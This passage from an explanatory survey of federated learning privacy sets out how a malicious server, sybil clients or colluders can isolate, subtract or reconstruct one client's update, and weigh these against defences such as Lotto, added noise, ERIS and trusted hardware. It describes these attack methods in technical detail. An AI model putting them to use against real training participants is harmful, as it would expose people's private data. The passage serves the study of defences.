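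The attack requires a server that can add devices, choose participants and change the model. Boenisch and colleagues argue that operators already have these powers. They cite a project in which Google researchers added 189 of their own devices to the training of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, alongside real users. The project shows that an operator can add sybils to a working system, but it isn't evidence that Google used them to read anyone's data. If an operator also controlled selection, 189 sybils could fill every place but the target's in any round of up to 190 clients. A few employees might be able to carry out the attack without the company's involvement, since Boenisch and colleagues note that two or three people are often enough to approve a change to a company's code. They also note that a server that attacks in only a few rounds can still train a useful model in the rest.

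### Missing noise

The target's own noise is weak by design. Let L be the greatest length that the system allows for an update, and let σ set the amount of noise. A client that wanted full protection without trusting anyone would add noise with variance σ²L² to each entry of its update. Under the distributed scheme that Boenisch and colleagues attacked, it adds noise with variance

σ²L² / (n − 1),

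so that the other n − 1 clients together supply the full amount. With 100 participants, one client's noise has a standard deviation of σL/√99, or about a tenth of the full σL. If the other 99 are sybils, that tenth is all the target has. Forcing the sybils to add noise would not help, because they could tell the server exactly what they had added.

A smaller group of colluders can weaken the privacy guarantee without isolating anyone. If c clients add no noise, the noise variance falls to (n − c)/(n − 1) of the intended total. Jiang and colleagues calculated the effect for 700 clients training an image classifier on FEMNIST, with 70 clients chosen at random in each of 50 rounds. They planned for a privacy budget, ε, of 6, but when 40% of the participants added no noise, ε reached 11.8 by the fiftieth round.

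Raising the privacy budget ε from 6 to 11.8 weakens the guarantee more than it may appear. Apart from a small probability of failure, one client's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 400 when ε is 6 and about 133,000 when it is 11.8. The noise shrinks far less, since removing 40% of its variance leaves 77% of its standard deviation. These figures describe what the system can guarantee, not data that an attacker recovered.

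Jiang and colleagues present this as a loss that occurs below the limit at which secure aggregation fails. Whether the loss occurs below that limit depends on t. With 28 colluders among 70 participants, the masks are safe from a lying server only if t is at least 50. The two-thirds rule would set t at 47, so the server could also remove the masks.

### Attacks that need no colluding clients

A malicious server can isolate a client's update without help from other clients, sybils, or control over who takes part. Boenisch and colleagues describe an attack by Pasquini and colleagues in which the server sends different models to different clients. Most receive a model that produces a gradient of zero whatever their data, while the target receives one that produces a normal gradient. The sum of the updates is then the target's update.

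Distributed noise still works against this attack, because the other clients are honest and add their shares of noise even when their gradients are zero. If those clients collude with the server, their noise no longer protects the target. In a round of 100, the standard deviation of the noise on the target's update would be about ten times as large with 99 honest clients as with 99 sybils.

A server can also carry out a partial attack just by choosing which clients take part in each round. In a second method from Nguyen and colleagues, the server runs one round with the victim and a group of honest clients, then repeats it with the same group and the same model but without the victim. The honest clients should send nearly the same updates both times, so the first sum minus the second is close to the victim's update. Secure aggregation works correctly in both rounds, but its guarantee covers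 each sum separately and doesn't stop the server from subtracting one from the other.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 after the model had converged, with 50 clients, six of whom took part in an ordinary round. They used the estimated update to guess whether particular images had been in the victim's training data. They were right 74.3% of the time on average, and 92% for one class of images, compared with 50% for random guessing. With colluders, the server would need one round instead of two and would get the exact update. This advantage grows under distributed noise, because the two-round estimate contains the noise from both rounds.

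Some protocols leak data because of design mistakes. In *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024) criticise MicroSecAgg for using the same mask in every round. Without help from colluding clients, anyone who obtains two of a client's masked updates can subtract one from the other, which cancels the mask and reveals how the update changed.

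A client can expose other clients' data even when the server is honest. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) study a single "maliciously curious" client that works out the combined gradient from two successive shared models and applies gradient inversion to it. Gradients tend to reveal more when a model is poorly trained, so the client also poisons the model with harmful updates that hold training back. Secure aggregation does not stop this attack, because the attack uses only the models that every participant receives.

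Yue and colleagues tested this with ten clients on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Reversing the sign of its gradient usually gave the attacker its most accurate reconstructions, but it also cut the model's accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 48.1%, which an operator would probably notice. Planting a backdoor was less conspicuous but helped less. After ten rounds, the reconstruction error was 1% to 11% lower than for a client that only listened, depending on the dataset and on how training began. Yue and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error that becomes smaller when training goes badly. A smaller upper bound does not prove that the error itself falls, so the evidence that poisoning makes reconstruction easier comes from the experiments.

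Defences sometimes helped the attacker. A passive malicious client reconstructed data more accurately under robust aggregation rules such as Krum and the median than under plain averaging. Yue and colleagues suggest that this is because these rules slow training and combine fewer clients' updates. Noise that clients added to their own updates also helped the attacker in roughly the first 20 rounds, apparently because it slowed training too, but strong noise protected the clients later.

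Yue and colleagues did not test colluding clients, but collusion would help this attacker in two ways. More attackers have a better chance of getting poisoned updates past a robust rule. Under plain averaging, c colluders can also subtract their own updates and search for images that account for only the remaining n − c. Subtraction does not work with a median, because a median is not a sum. It is unnecessary with the basic form of Krum, because the server adopts a single client's update. The colluders can check whether that update is one of theirs, and if it is not, the change in the shared model is an honest client's whole update.

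## What can keep collusion within safe limits?

Many attacks on honest clients become practical because the server chooses which clients take part in each round. One remedy is to take that choice away from the server. Others make an honest client's protection depend less on who else takes part.

### Letting clients draw lots

Even if only 1% of 100,000 clients are dishonest, a colluding server can select only dishonest clients for a round of a few hundred. Jiang and colleagues designed Lotto to keep the dishonest clients' share of each round close to that 1%.

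In Lotto, each client draws its own lot with a verifiable random function. The client feeds in its secret key and the round number, and gets back a random-looking number and a proof. Anyone with the client's public key can check the proof. Only one number is valid for each key and round, so a client cannot keep drawing until it wins. A round then has four steps:

1. The server announces the round number, the population size N and the number of places n. Clients refuse a round number that they have seen before, or a population below an agreed minimum.
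2. Each client draws a number between 0 and m, and volunteers if it is below αnm/N. The factor α is about 1.3, so that there are usually more volunteers than places.
3. The server cuts the volunteers to exactly n, which it should do at random, and sends every participant the list with all the numbers and proofs.
4. Each participant checks the proofs and signs the list. It continues only if the others have signed the same list.

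The server can still cheat in the third step by discarding only honest volunteers, which raises the colluders' expected share by a factor of up to α. With n = 300 in the example above, a fair draw would include 3 colluders on average, and a rigged one up to 3.9. The server would need 102 colluders to unmask an update under the two-thirds threshold. The minimum population guards against a related attack, in which the server understates N so that more clients volunteer and it can discard more honest ones.

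Jiang and colleagues also calculated how Lotto affects distributed noise, which colluders can weaken by adding no noise of their own. For a model trained on FEMNIST, the privacy budget ε was 1.8 with Lotto and 265 when the server could choose participants freely.

In tests with populations of 100 to 700 clients, Lotto lengthened a round by at most about 10%, as measured at the server. Participants' running time rose by up to 40%, but this had little effect on the length of the round because they work in parallel. A variant in which the server computes the draw from public keys adds less than 4% to participants' running time. However, it lets the server work out in advance which rounds a client will join, and so plan an attack on a particular client.

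Operators often prefer clients that are fast or have useful data, and other clients cannot check these judgements. Lotto therefore lets the server exclude a fixed share of the population before the draw. A dishonest server would exclude only honest clients, so if 5% of the population is dishonest and the server may exclude 75%, the dishonest share of the remaining pool can reach 20%.

Lotto replaces trust in the server's choice with trust in a key registry, which clients contact directly. The registry issues the keys for the draw, because a client that made its own could keep making new ones until one won. Jiang and colleagues argue that registering millions of false identities would cost too much, since registries usually require a unique, verifiable identifier. The Hong Kong post office, for example, asks for a personal ID before it issues a certificate.

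If sybils can register freely, Lotto still draws clients fairly, but from a population that the attacker controls. With about 35,000 sybils against 100,000 honest clients, a server that rigs the third step could fill a third of the places in an average round, which is roughly the share it needs to unmask an update.

### Adding more noise

Clients can also add extra noise in case colluders withhold theirs. As before, let L be the maximum length of an update and σ the noise setting. If at most c of the n clients collude, each client can add noise with variance σ²L²/(n − c), so that the honest clients' noise is enough for privacy. If every client adds its noise, the total variance is n/(n − c) times what privacy requires. With n = 100 and c = 40, the standard deviation is then 29% larger than necessary.

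At c = n − 1, every client adds the full amount of noise and doesn't have to rely on anyone else's. The standard deviation of the noise in the sum is then √n times what privacy requires, or ten times for 100 clients. In *ERIS*, Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues (2026) measured how such fully local noise affects accuracy. With ε = 10, accuracy fell from 79.60% to 53.97% on film reviews, little better than guessing, and from 34.86% to 19.00% on CIFAR-10. Each client had at most 128 training examples, and clients with more data might lose less accuracy.

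Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues (2022), in *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy*, tried to keep more noise on an honest client's update without adding more noise to the total. In their protocol, each client sends every other client two noise values, both hidden by the same random mask. The recipient picks one at random and adds it to its model weights. The sender subtracts the mask from its own upload, so the masks cancel in the sum. Even if all the other clients collude, they do not know which value from each pair the honest client used.

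Byrd and colleagues claim that n − 1 colluders leave n − 1 times as much noise on the honest client's weights as they would under ordinary distributed noise. This overstates the noise, because it adds up the sizes of independent noise values as if they all had the same sign. The values partly cancel, so the total of 100 is typically about 11 times the size of one. Byrd and colleagues also assume that colluders subtract nothing, although colluders know both values in each pair they sent. In simulations, subtracting the average of each pair helped them only a little.

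The main security proof covers only parties that follow the protocol. In the basic version, a malicious colluder could send two equal values and then know exactly which noise to subtract. The protocol also assumes that no client drops out, which is unrealistic for phones.

### Changing how updates are combined

A sum of updates from many honest clients can still expose part of one client's update. If only one client has a non-zero value at some position, the sum at that position is that client's value. A malicious server can alter the model to make this happen. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that withholds the sum at such positions.

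Each client adds an extra mask wherever its update is not zero and lists those positions. A small group of helpers, drawn from the users, counts how many clients listed each position and releases the masks only where the count is high enough. If the server forges an honest client's list, the helpers' masks no longer match those in the sum, and the value stays hidden. Colluding clients can list positions falsely, so the helpers require k + c clients to list a position, where c is the largest number of clients that might collude. This ensures that at least k honest clients contributed.

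With 256 clients and a model of 5 million parameters, with the extra mask on a tenth of them, the protocol added 7.6 seconds of computing per round. Traffic rose by 21% for clients and 7% for the server. Accuracy loss depends on how much the clients' data overlaps. On MNIST, it was about one percentage point when clients had similar data, but up to five points when each client had images of only two digits and the helpers required 20 or 30 contributors.

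Planning for more colluders makes these losses more likely. If k is at least 2 and the protocol allows for n − 1 colluders, no position can reach k + c claims, so the server learns nothing and training stops. The protocol therefore still needs a believable limit on c, and Suimon and colleagues assume that public randomness selects the clients. They also assume that fewer than a third of the helpers collude or drop out. The protocol hides values, but the server and helpers can see which positions each client changed, and these positions can reveal properties of the client's data.

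ERIS, the system that Fenoglio and colleagues propose, has no central server to collect whole updates. Each client cuts its update into A separate pieces and sends each piece to a different aggregator, which is itself a client. The aggregators average their pieces, and the clients put the results back together. The model is exactly what a central server would have produced by averaging. For a model with d parameters trained for T rounds, what one aggregator can learn about a client's data is at most

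dT·C/A,

where C limits the information in a single parameter. The pieces do not overlap, so the bound for a coalition of a aggregators is a times as large. If all A collude, they have the whole update.

Fenoglio and colleagues suggest increasing the number of aggregators, A, in proportion to the size of the coalition they expect. That works if the number of colluders is fixed. But if a fixed share of clients collude and the aggregators are chosen from the clients at random, increasing A also adds colluding aggregators, so the coalition sees the same fraction of each update as before.

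On CIFAR-10 with 50 aggregators, ERIS reached 34.84% accuracy, compared with 34.86% for plain averaging. An attacker with one aggregator's view could tell whether an example was in the training data 63.02% of the time, down from 68.46% for a server that saw whole updates. Fully local noise gave almost the same protection (63.35%) but reduced accuracy far more. Unlike noise, ERIS gives no differential privacy guarantee for individual records.

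Two-server schemes split each number in an update into two parts instead of dividing the update by position. In *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning*, the client subtracts a pseudorandom vector from its update and sends the result to the first server. The second server has the client's key, so it can generate the same vector. Each server adds up its parts, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates. Uploads are about as large as unencrypted ones, and a client took 18 milliseconds to prepare an update of 20,000 values.

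No client holds shares of another client's secret, so one server and any number of clients cannot use the two-stories attack. But if the two servers collude, they can read every update without help from any client. The scheme therefore depends on two organisations staying independent rather than on a limit on the number of colluding clients. Subtraction also remains possible, because the clients still learn the exact sum.

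### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. They can also sign a statement of exactly which program is running, so that a remote client can check it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system based on such hardware.

Before uploading anything, a phone receives a policy that lists every program allowed to process its data, how often each may do so, and what noise each must add to the results. The phone also receives a signed statement about the "ledger", a program that keeps the decryption keys. If the phone accepts both, it encrypts its data so that only the ledger can unlock it. The ledger gives keys only to programs that the policy names, and counts each use. Google publishes its approvals of ledger programs and policies in a public log, and phones can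 refuse any that are not in the log. Since the programs are open source, outsiders can inspect all the code that might process a phone's data.

The system's privacy guarantee holds even if every other client is fake, though the system does not keep sybils out. A program inside the hardware limits each client's contribution and adds the full amount of noise once, to the total. Sybils therefore have no noise to withhold, and the total does not need √n times the noise that privacy requires. Sybils can still poison the model, because the hardware checks how the server processes data but not whether clients submit honest data.

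Clients must now trust the chip maker instead of each other. Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels, such as memory access patterns that might reveal keys or noise, from their threat model. In their March 2025 revision, they add that phones could also require an independent auditor to approve the programs, but that the production system did not yet do this.

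Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, point out two further weaknesses of trusted hardware. The operator still controls the network, so it can block messages, and it may be able to restart a program from an earlier saved state. An operator that can do both can average n updates to get G₁, go back, leave out one client and average the rest to get G₂. That client's update is then

nG₁ − (n − 1)G₂.

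The attack resembles the two-round attack on secure aggregation, but it is exact because the other clients' updates are the same both times.

According to Wu and colleagues, Google's ledger prevents this replay, but the operator can still influence selection by blocking clients. In one of their experiments, 30 of 100 clients had pictures of trucks, and a server that excluded 25 of those 30 produced a model that recognised trucks poorly. In Google's system, blocking clients threatens the model more than privacy, since the noise does not depend on who else takes part.

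DIST-FL, a system by Wu and colleagues, spreads the work over 2f + 1 servers with trusted hardware, of which at most f may be malicious. The leading server can combine updates only after f + 1 servers, including itself, have confirmed which updates they received. At least one of these servers is honest, so the leader cannot drop an honest client unnoticed. In tests on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients, DIST-FL performed about as well as a single trusted server. However, it needs an honest majority of servers and assumes that authentication has already kept sybils out.

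### Hiding updates while checking them

Most of these measures protect honest clients' data and do little against colluders who poison the model. Secure aggregation even hinders defenses against poisoning, because it hides the individual updates that Krum and similarity filters compare. Two-server schemes have the same problem, because each server's part of an update looks random. An ERIS aggregator could apply a robust rule to the pieces it receives, but it would evaluate each client using only a fraction of its update.

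Input validation is a partial solution. In protocols such as ACORN, each client sends its hidden update with a zero-knowledge proof that the update meets some condition, such as a maximum length. The proof reveals nothing else about the update. A length limit stops a client acting alone from replacing the whole model with one enormous update.

Colluders can still all send updates of length B in the same direction. Together they shift the average by

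c × B/n = cB/n.

If 20 of 100 clients collude, they can shift the average update by 0.2B in every round. Honest updates partly cancel. If the other 80 updates also have length B but are all at right angles to one another, they move the average by only √80 × B/100, or about 0.09B, which is less than half as far as the colluders move it. Over 50 rounds, the colluders can push the model 10B in their chosen direction. A tighter limit reduces this shift but also shortens honest updates.

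A length check also cannot detect a backdoor, and CollaPois often succeeded even against defences that clip updates. Validation does not protect an honest client surrounded by sybils either, because the sybils can send updates of all zeros, which pass any length limit.

Trusted hardware can avoid the conflict because a program inside it can compare individual updates that the operator cannot read. But Krum's result would still expose one client's update, so the program must add noise before releasing the result. Wu and colleagues show that without noise, an operator that can restart the program can leave out one client at a time to find out whose update Krum chose. The operator can then exclude that client and run Krum again to get another client's update.
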